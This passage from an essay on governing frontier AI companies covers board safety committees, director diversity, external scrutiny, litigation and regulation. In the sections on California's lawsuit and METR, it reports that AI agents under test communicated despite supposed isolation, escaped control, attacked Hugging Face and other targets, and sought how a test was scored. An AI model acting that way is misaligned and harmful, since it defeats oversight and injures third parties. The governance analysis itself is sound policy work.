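| Questioning an outside evaluator | 3 |
| Discussing the decision and writing down the reasons | 4 |
| Total | 25 |

Six important releases a year would take 150 hours, or nearly four full working weeks. A whole board that meets eight times a year for four hours has only 32 hours for everything, including pay, strategy and finance. It can't do this work, but a committee could if its members treated it as a serious part-time job.

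The committee would also need perhaps three or four technical staff who answer to it and not to the chief executive. They could rerun a suspicious test and tell directors which ten pages of the 200 matter. The cost would be trivial for a company that spends billions on computing power, so if a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee really has no staff, that is hard to excuse. The directors and their staff would need access to raw results, models used only internally, and employee complaints. Otherwise they could review only what managers chose to show them.

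Busy people are a poor fit for this job. According to *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2004), companies where most outside directors sat on three or more boards were less profitable. They were also no more likely to replace the chief executive after bad results than companies with boards dominated by insiders. Besides Sam Altman, at least four of the OpenAI Foundation's directors run other companies, which surely takes more time than sitting on a third board.

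Concentrating the work among a few directors can also weaken a board's strategic advice. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, found that when most independent directors served on at least two of the three main committees, boards monitored managers better but gave weaker strategic advice. For an AI company with a public mission, better monitoring is probably worth the weaker advice, because its founders can get that advice elsewhere.

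### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen want state law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee, modeled on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. The company would recruit its three members, all independent experts in AI safety, from universities, AI laboratories and private industry. The committee would consult experts inside and outside the company, recommend safety rules to the full board, and require regular audits.

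The proposal would make at least a few directors responsible for knowing about safety, which is more than many companies do now. It has three weaknesses.

Requiring a committee by law doesn't give its members time to run it well. When Amazon gave a board committee responsibility for environmental and social issues, Shapira and colleagues found that it still met only about four times a year. They think regulators should tell companies how to behave and let them decide who does the work internally. A new committee with new members avoids part of this problem, but Fan and Nguyen don't specify how many hours its members should work or how many staff they should have.

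Another weakness is that expertise doesn't determine whose interests the committee should serve. Fan and Nguyen expect it to make safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders", who would bear only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe.

The hardest problem is finding the members. Fan and Nguyen describe venture capital as a world where everybody knows everybody, and suggest that the investors' trade association could publish a list of candidates. People who wanted to be listed would have some reason to avoid a reputation for blocking investors' products.

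OpenAI's early boards show how quickly ties can remove a qualified director. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had given OpenAI $30 million, joined the board to help oversee its work on safety and governance. He left in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Reid Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of LinkedIn, resigned in March 2023 to avoid conflicts with his investments. Both departures were proper, but they left the board with fewer people who understood the company.

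A company could recruit directors from outside the AI industry. Specialists in aviation safety, nuclear power, infectious disease or computer security know how dangerous systems fail and how managers explain away warnings, and many have never worked for an AI company. They would need several months to learn about language models, but that is reasonable if the board gains three or four directors with no obligations to the industry.

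Founders can also use the demand for expertise to get rid of critics. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees wrote to the directors who had dismissed Altman, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They had a point, but they also wanted their chief executive back, which would have given them reason to say the same about a well-prepared board.

### Three kinds of diversity

People who ask for a more diverse board can mean different things. Demographic diversity concerns characteristics such as sex, age, race and nationality. Professional diversity concerns what directors have studied and done for a living. Ideological diversity concerns what they believe, including how dangerous they think AI is and whose interests they think matter most.

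Directors can differ in nationality, profession or opinion without differing in the other two. Four directors from four continents might all have computer science degrees from Stanford and ten years at AI laboratories, while two engineers with almost identical careers might disagree completely about whether to build superhuman AI. Paul Christiano shares a profession with OpenAI's researchers, but when he joined the Foundation's board he publicly warned that the industry was not on course to control the danger. Anthropic's trustees mostly come from government and universities, so their professional backgrounds differ from the founders', but the public knows little about how far the trustees and founders disagree about risk.

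Researchers have mostly studied demographic diversity, which is the easiest kind to count. *Does Gender Matter?* (Pletzer, Nikolova and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, combined the results of 20 studies covering 3,097 companies. The correlation between the percentage of women on a board and the company's financial performance was 0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A correlation that small would explain about 0.01% of the differences in performance between companies.

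So there is little reason to expect a company to make more money, or less, because it appoints more women to its board. A more representative board might still serve a public mission better. Directors who all speak English at home may not think to ask whether a model's safeguards work in Hausa or Bengali. People can also reasonably want a say in a technology that will affect them, whether or not giving them one raises profits.

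Shared backgrounds seem to make directors more lenient. Tung describes a study by Hwang and Kim of the 100 largest American companies between 1996 and 2005. They recorded whether independent directors shared a university, military service, a home region, an academic discipline or an industry with the chief executive. Among companies whose audit committees were formally independent, the chief executive's bonus averaged $734,000 more when at least one committee member had such ties to him. The average bonus was $2.6 million.

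Tung points out that the study left out some other influences on pay, such as whether the chief executive was already in office when the director joined. But the result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants expert directors, because two of the five ties, a shared discipline and a shared industry, are what companies look for in an expert.

### Cognitive distance at OpenAI

Roberto Tallarita calls the missing quality cognitive distance, meaning how far a director's knowledge and assumptions differ from those of the people who run the company. Board Agenda reports that he wanted AI companies to seek more of it than ordinary companies do, and to "aggressively reward time commitment and robust open-minded discussion".

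He suspected that OpenAI's board had too little distance from the company both before and after November 2023. The board that dismissed Altman may have had too many AI experts, and its replacement had more mainstream business people. Either background can leave a director close to the company, because an AI researcher may see technical risks much as its engineers do, and a technology executive may share its managers' belief that a good company grows as fast as it can.

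Tallarita's description of the earlier board is only partly convincing. Half of its members worked for OpenAI, which supports him, but Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were hardly too close to Altman's way of thinking, since they voted to dismiss him. The four directors who voted to remove him seem to have lacked a colleague who thought differently from them, such as someone who had negotiated with a trade union or rescued a failing company. Directors need to think differently from one another as well as from the founder.

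The present board has the opposite gap. Several of its members have long experience with investors, employees and large organisations, but fewer would notice if a test report left out the most important test.

### How different is too different?

The economist Bart Nooteboom proposed a simple way to think about this trade-off. When two people's knowledge differs more, each can tell the other more that is new, but each understands less of what the other says. Let d be the distance between a director and the founders, from 0 for identical minds to 1 for complete strangers. If novelty equals d and understanding equals 1 − d, the value of the director's contribution is

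d × (1 − d)

This is zero at both extremes and highest when d is 0.5. Ruth Adler, the hypothetical director who used to run the company's research, would be near the bottom of the scale. The scores below are invented.

| Director | Distance (d) | Understanding (1 − d) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler, the former research head | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| A biosecurity specialist who has tested AI models | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
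| A retired judge with no technical help | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Adler understands nearly everything but rarely notices anything the founders have missed. The judge might notice a great deal that they miss if she could follow more of the discussion.

Suppose good staff explain technical matters so well that directors' understanding falls more slowly with distance, as 1 − 0.7 × d. The judge's value then rises from 0.09 to 0.33, slightly above the specialist's, which rises to about 0.32. Adler's value hardly changes, because she didn't need the help. On these assumptions the best distance moves from 0.5 to about 0.7. If a board has capable staff, it can therefore choose directors who think very differently from the founders. Otherwise it has to choose people who already understand the technology.

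In *Optimal Cognitive Distance and Absorptive Capacity* (2006), Nooteboom, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues tested the idea on 994 alliances that 116 chemical, car and pharmaceutical companies formed with one another between 1986 and 1996. They measured the distance between partners by comparing the kinds of technology each had patented, then counted new patents.

In fields that were new to a company, the number of patents first rose with the distance between the company and its partners and then fell, as predicted. It peaked at a distance of 38.1 on a scale from 0 to 100, where companies produced 162% more of these patents than they would have with partners identical to themselves. In fields where a company was already active, greater distance only reduced the number of patents.

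The researchers expected companies with more technical experience to cope better with distant partners, but the advantage of experience shrank as distance grew. The journal version, *Optimal Cognitive Distance and Absorptive Capacity* (2007), attributes this to the difficulty of finding anything new when you already know a lot. Training directors may have the same side effect. A judge who spends five years learning from the company's engineers will understand them better, but may also start to think like them. This is a reason to limit how long directors serve, and to have staff who don't depend on the company's engineers for everything they know.

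Patents are very different from safety decisions, and companies in an alliance don't vote on whether to stop each other's products. Nobody has found the best distance for a board, so 38.1 is not a target. But the difference between new and familiar fields suggests that an unusual outlook could be a director's most useful quality when a committee asks which dangers the usual tests would miss, though it may add little when the committee checks whether staff completed those tests.

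It matters how many directors think differently from the founders, as well as how differently they think. *Empirical tests of optimal cognitive distance* treats these as separate parts of variety. One such director on a board of nine is easy to outvote and may get tired of objecting, whereas three can check one another's reasoning and share the work.

### Should members of the public join the board?

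The Corporate Governance Institute's *Boards of AI companies* reports that Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, wants members of the public on AI companies' boards to provide democratic oversight and protect society from runaway developments. Of all the directors proposed, these would be the furthest removed from founders. They could see what was happening inside the company and act differently from regulators.

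The institute replies that adding members of the public to a board of executives and experts would be disruptive, and that other directors might find them a nuisance before they noticed any benefit. This objection is weak on its own, since a director who makes life harder for a careless chief executive is doing her job. Two other dangers are more serious.

Public members may defer to the experts. Imagine a teacher who joins the board of an AI company and hears three famous scientists say that a model is safe. She has an hour to decide and no staff to help her. She will probably vote with them, and the company can then say that the public's representative approved.

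If public members don't defer, the board may split into factions. Directors who expect a fight share less information with each other and do more of the board's business outside meetings. A split can also strengthen the people the board is supposed to check, especially at a company like Anthropic, where the chief executive breaks ties.

How the company chose these members would matter a great deal. A founder who picked them could choose admirers. An election might attract people with a cause to promote, and a lottery would produce some members who didn't want the work. Matteo Gatti suggested in Jotwell giving vetoes to directors chosen by affected groups. Such vetoes would give public members real power but also make deadlock more likely.

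Still, public members would have one advantage over experienced directors, who may be ashamed to admit that they don't understand something. Nobody expects a teacher to understand a safety report on first reading, so her role could be to refuse her approval until somebody has explained the decision in plain language. That might have been enough at Enron. A single unpaid public member would have little influence, but two or three with paid time, training and access to the committee's staff would be worth trying.

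### A checklist for each test

No study has tested these lists as a whole, and a board could meet most items and still decide badly. The items outsiders can verify are the easiest to satisfy for show. For example, a company can appoint a famous scientist to its board and never let her talk to its testers.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose who sits on each board committee, what the committee is for and how often it meets. Those rules will now apply to Anthropic, but not to OpenAI, which is not yet listed.

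**Competence**

| What to look for | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|
| A committee is responsible for the company's most dangerous technology | Yes, if the company publishes its committees and their duties |
| At least two of its members have worked on the relevant dangers | Yes, from their careers |
| Members have enough time for the work | Partly; their other jobs are usually public, but their hours are not |
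| The committee has technical staff who answer only to it | Only if the company names them or describes their jobs |
| Members have tried the models and questioned testers without managers present | No, unless the directors say so publicly or under oath |
| Every director can explain what would make the company stop a release | No, unless somebody questions them in public |
| Directors who can't keep up leave the board | Partly; departures are public, but the reasons may not be |

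**Difference of outlook**

| What to look for | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|
| Directors come from several fields besides AI, technology and finance | Yes, from their careers |
| At least two disagreed with the founders about risk before they joined | Yes, if they had written or spoken about it |
| Most directors did not study, work or invest with the founders | Partly; jobs and degrees are easier to trace than friendships |
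| People other than the founders and sitting directors choose some members | Yes, if the appointment rules are public |
| Non-specialists get technical explanations from somebody other than managers | No, unless the company describes how it briefs them |
| Objections sometimes change a decision | Only if the board publishes its reasons and any dissent |

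## Who outside the company can check how directors read the mission?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have more power than any other outsiders to check how an AI company's directors interpret its mission. They have that power only over OpenAI, because a charity controls it. Judges, regulators, outside evaluators and employees can each check something narrower, such as whether a company misled the public or broke its own safety rules.

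The third proposed test of a board, after competence and difference of outlook, is external scrutiny, meaning that people the board neither appoints nor pays review its decisions. This could supply some of the motive and measure of success that financial independence lacks. If a director must explain her votes to somebody she can't replace, a careless vote may get her sued or damage her reputation. She also has to give reasons that other people can check later.

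Suppose a board delays 20 models over several years, each time recording a 20% chance that a careless rival will take the lead during the delay. If the directors judge rivals well, a careless rival should take the lead about four times. If this happens ten times or more, the directors probably underestimate rivals, because bad luck alone would produce that result less than once in 300 times. Few boards will delay 20 models, but directors could also record forecasts about more common events, such as whether outside testers will get past a new safeguard. The founders could record their own forecasts too, which would help show whose judgment deserves more trust.

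| Who checks | What they can see | What they can make a company do |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general | Documents they subpoena; at OpenAI, also regular briefings and notice of major changes | Whatever a judge orders after they sue |
| Shareholders with a large enough stake | Documents and testimony, if their lawsuit gets that far | Whatever a judge orders |
| Regulators in California and the EU | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Follow the rules or pay a fine |
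| Outside evaluators | What the company shows them | Nothing |
| Employees | A lot about their own work | Nothing, though they can alert an attorney general |
| Advisory boards | What the company agrees to share | Usually nothing |

### Attorneys general

A state attorney general has much more power over a charity than over an ordinary business. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who works on the Not For Private Gain campaign, explained in the podcast episode *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* that this power extended to OpenAI's business because the charity controlled it.

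The two attorneys general have already changed OpenAI's plans once. In December 2024 the company proposed to turn its charity into a minority shareholder that would fund health care, education and science. After they objected, OpenAI kept the charity in control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Attorney General Kathy Jennings spent more than a year on her review and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Whitmer thought the result was much better than the original plan but still a loss for the public. He said the charity was supposed to govern AGI for everyone's benefit under the earlier structure once OpenAI had built it, whereas now the company can sell it like any other product.

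OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice lets state officials meet members of a Foundation board committee twice a year and the company's senior managers every quarter. OpenAI must give them timely information about its operations and progress towards the mission. It must also give 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares or a move of either headquarters out of California. The public has never seen the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its approval rights, but the state is entitled to a copy. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

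These powers are useful, but officials need time and expertise to use them, and Tallarita doubted in 2024 that attorneys general have the staff. The agreement requires the Foundation to pay for outside experts when the state reviews a change that requires notice, but not when the state wants to know whether a new model is safe. Not For Private Gain found nothing public about how often the meetings happen or what anyone says at them, so outsiders can't tell whether officials have ever asked a director how she interprets the mission.

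No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general supervises its mission in this way. A state could still sue Anthropic for misleading its customers, as it could any business.

### Who can take the directors to court?

Shareholders who sue a public benefit corporation over its mission are unlikely to win. Whitmer thought they would have a better chance at OpenAI if the suit concerned safety, because directors there must consider only the mission on safety questions. But the plaintiff would need 2% of the shares. Microsoft and the Foundation both have enough, but Microsoft profits when OpenAI sells more, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board they would be suing.

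Elon Musk instead accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust, arguing that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had abandoned the purpose for which people gave the charity money. In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors rejected his claims in less than two hours. They did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, which was about timing, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

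Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with the jury and dismissed the case. She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI's other founders said Musk had known about the company's plans all along. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, PBS reported.

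Deadlines like this are reasonable, since nobody should have to defend a decision from twenty years ago. But if a mission erodes slowly, the earliest changes may be too old to challenge by the time anyone notices the pattern.

The trial failed to enforce the mission, but it produced Zico Kolter's account of the SSC's delays and much of what the public knows about why directors distrusted Altman in 2023. Witnesses had to answer questions from hostile lawyers under oath. A trial is an expensive way to learn how a safety committee works, and this one depended on a billionaire with a competing AI company being angry enough to sue.

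### Safety rules with fines attached

California and the European Union have both made safety promises partly enforceable. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most strictly to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Companies must follow their framework, review it every year and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

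The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They have to publish only summaries, and only where doing so helps reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the limit is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

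Under both sets of rules, a regulator checks whether a company does what it has promised. The directors never have to show that the promises fit the mission, and the company writes most of them itself.

OpenAI's experience suggests how this can go wrong. It wrote its Preparedness Framework before SB 53 or the EU code took effect. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with both. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "watered-down" and points out that it is the one that exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53.

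| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the most dangerous level | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The last difference matters because a model that OpenAI was using only internally did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have written a narrower document simply because careful lawyers tell clients to promise regulators only what they are certain to deliver. But if every company does the same, regulators will be able to fine companies only for breaking promises that are easy to keep.

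### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he sued both the company and the Foundation, the charity that is supposed to oversee it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

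This is good evidence that compulsion matters. OpenAI had published a long technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August, and its managers were supposed to meet state officials every quarter, yet the official count tripled once the state began investigating. The California Attorney General alleges that even then, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information.

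OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has yet decided whether Bonta's allegations are true.

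Bonta's two claims are that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. A judge could rule on both claims without deciding what it means for AGI to benefit humanity. That makes the case easier to win than Musk's, but a victory might not settle much about the mission.

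The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a tiny amount for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted a violation for each of a million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants the court to order it to change its practices. Such an order could matter more than the money, because the directors would have to obey it whatever they thought the mission required.

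### METR and the dismissed researchers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August 2026. They found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another, although OpenAI believed they were isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI was scoring it. The agents' motive could affect how engineers try to prevent another attack, and OpenAI's customers would have had little chance of discovering it themselves.

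METR investigated the agents, not the directors, so its work can't show what the SSC knew. Like other evaluators, it can't demand access to models, records or staff, and a company that dislikes its results can invite a different evaluator next time. But evaluators can compare companies. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, mentions METR's testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. A director who heard this could ask whether her own company does the same.

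In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

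Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. A company that holds dangerous information needs rules about who may pass it on, and safety researchers should have to follow them. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees have seen three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute that involved an outside evaluator, and some will probably tell METR less as a result. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing a clear rule about what staff may tell evaluators without asking first.

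SB 53 offers only limited protection to employees who report dangers. A large AI developer can't punish employees who work on its most serious risks for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger, but this protection doesn't cover telling a private evaluator such as METR. The law also requires large developers to let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company and to share the reports with directors at least every quarter. Those reports could help directors more than anything an outsider does, because they contain information the chief executive hasn't selected.

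### Advisory boards and Meta's Oversight Board

A company can also create a separate board to judge its conduct. The company has to choose the board's responsibilities, legal form, members, decision-making process and resources, and these choices determine whether the board can act when the company disagrees with it. Employees on the board understand the company well, but managers can dismiss them. Outsiders are harder to silence but may see only what the company shows them.

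Companies have abandoned or ignored several such boards. Google closed an outside council on AI in 2019, about a week after announcing it, because employees objected to two of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. The members had attracted attention but had no power to stop the project.

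Meta's Oversight Board is the best working precedent for outside review. It reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. Meta funds it through a trust several years in advance, so managers can't easily cut off its money after an unwelcome decision. Members work part-time for reported six-figure salaries. They serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and choose later members themselves.

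In 2021 Meta's Oversight Board ruled that the company had been wrong to suspend Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely, because its rules contained no such penalty. Meta then set a limit of two years. But the board's role on general policy is only advisory. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, and the board later complained that the company had announced the change hastily. Critics also accuse the board of avoiding the most controversial questions.

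An AI company could give an outside board the final say on individual releases in the same way. The comparison with Meta suggests such a board would be more useful for judging whether a particular model is safe than for deciding whether the company should race its rivals. It would also have less room for error than Meta's board, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, whereas Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed.

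The members would still need to interpret the mission, and a company that chose the first members could pick people who shared its views. A contract might not bind the company firmly either, since a court may order a company that breaks one to pay compensation rather than do what it promised. Special shares give stronger rights, which is why Anthropic's trust can elect directors rather than just recommend them.

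### What would a useful mission report contain?

OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Unlike a lawsuit, a report can show how directors think before anything has gone wrong. But the agreement does not list what the report must cover, so OpenAI could satisfy the wording with a promotional brochure.

Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics in September. The invented examples below show how the company could address six of them without informing readers, and what it could disclose to let readers check how its directors read the mission.

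| Topic | An empty statement | A disclosure that outsiders could use |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of safety decisions | "We take a broad view of safety." | The wording of the SSC's contract, and whether lobbying or military contracts count |
| The committee's decisions | "The committee provided robust oversight." | The date, length and reason for each delay |
| Resources | "The committee had extensive support." | The number of staff, their budget and their access to unreleased models |
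| Incidents | "Managers kept the committee informed." | When managers learned of each serious incident and when they told the committee |
| Divided loyalties | "Directors completed their training." | Decisions in which their two duties conflicted, and whether the Foundation had its own lawyer |
| Independence | "Most directors are independent." | Which ones, and how the board judged each of their business ties |

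The other two topics are whether the Foundation's powers would survive a stock-market listing and how OpenAI would carry out its stop-and-assist commitment. On the second, directors could show a lot about how they read the mission by saying which facts would persuade them that a rival was close, and who would decide whether that rival was safe enough to help.

Directors should also explain how much risk they would accept for a given benefit, and whether they consider the interests of future generations. Few will want to publish a number, but they could describe one difficult decision, with the strongest argument on each side and why they rejected one. Even readers who disagreed could then see the directors' reasoning.

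The report would be more credible if someone outside the company checked it, as auditors check its accounts. An auditor could confirm that the SSC delayed a model for 19 days without being able to judge whether that was long enough.

### Could scrutiny make directors worse?

Directors already have a reason to be too cautious, because people blame them for disasters but not for delayed cures. Outside scrutiny can strengthen that reason. Suppose releasing a model would save 1,000 lives through better medical research but carries a 1% chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people. The expected death toll is 100, so the release is worthwhile on these numbers. But if an accident would bring a director lawsuits and disgrace that she would pay $10 million to avoid, approving the release has an expected personal cost of $100,000, while delaying it costs her nothing.

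This is a good reason to make directors justify delays as well as releases, and to judge them on what they knew at the time. It is a weaker reason to exempt them from outside checks, because OpenAI's directors now face strong commercial pressure to release models quickly, and some pressure in the other direction may bring them closer to the right decision.

Directors may also start doing things because they will look good in the record. If a report has to state how many hours they spent with testers, they will spend the hours whether or not they learn anything. They could also discuss their real doubts by phone and write minutes that no lawyer could use against them. Any fixed list of requirements encourages this. An investigator who can choose her own questions is harder to prepare for, and Musk's lawyers learned things about the SSC that OpenAI had not published.

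The worry about secrets is partly justified. Publishing a full account of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen would be dangerous, and publishing a new training method could help competitors. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from what they publish, as long as they explain the omissions where they safely can and keep the full version for five years. Regulators and evaluators can also read confidential material. But much of what outsiders want to know about directors, such as how many staff a committee has, could be published without either risk.

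The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders have aims of their own. Musk owns a competitor. Voters elect the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who may gain from suing an unpopular company. Not For Private Gain opposed OpenAI's restructuring from the start, and shareholders mostly want higher profits. State governments punished the parent company of Ben & Jerry's for a decision that Ben & Jerry's directors had made in the name of the mission. None of these outsiders has a better claim than the directors to know what humanity wants.

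So it would be a mistake to give any one of them the final say over what the mission means, but they are much more useful for establishing facts. Musk's rivalry with OpenAI does not make Kolter's testimony false, and an ambitious attorney general still has to prove her case to a judge. Checkers can also correct one another because evaluators, state officials and rival companies don't all share the same motives, such as winning votes or selling AI models. In June 2025, Dorff and Whitmer suggested an independent commission of AI experts with the power to enforce OpenAI's obligations. Its members would know more about AI than most state lawyers, though someone would still have to choose them.

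### The case for public regulation

Tallarita and Leo Strine, the former Delaware judge, both think that society has to rely mainly on public regulation. Strine points to companies that sold tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol for years, while their shareholders often kept the profits and other people paid for the damage. He sees no reason to trust AI developers more than the developers of earlier technologies. He compares competition for profit to a football match, in which even the cleanest players start to foul if the referee lets everyone else do it.

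Founders often argue that they should release a model because a less careful rival will release one anyway. A director can't stop that rival, because she can bind only her own company. A law that requires every developer to run the same test addresses this argument by removing the advantage of skipping the test, so a cautious board no longer has to choose between safety and keeping up. But the law has to cover the rivals that matter, and Strine thinks the United States, the EU and other rich countries will have to cooperate.

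Strine also wants companies to start out under strict liability, which means paying for the harm their AI causes even if nobody can prove they were careless. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and a $30 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution saves the public $50 million on average, so the company should take it. But if victims must prove carelessness and succeed only a fifth of the time, skipping the precaution costs the company an average of $20 million, which is less than the precaution itself. Under strict liability, the company would pay for the full loss, so taking the precaution would save it money. Strine would later let companies defend themselves with reliable evidence that their AI was safe, but he would never accept ignorance of how it works as an excuse.

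Liability works badly for the largest disasters. A company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, even if it causes $50 trillion of damage, and compensation is no use to people who have died. Somebody has to be able to stop a company before it causes such a disaster. SB 53 and the EU code give regulators more information and the power to impose fines, but regulators who must rely on a framework the company wrote can't fully decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

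Strine recognizes that regulation has its own weakness, because technology companies spend heavily to persuade officials to leave them alone and sometimes lobby against the goals they claim to support. He would ban American companies from giving to partisan committees and require a large majority of shareholders to approve any political spending. The shareholder vote would do little at companies that their founders control, such as SpaceX, where Musk could approve his own plan to influence regulators.
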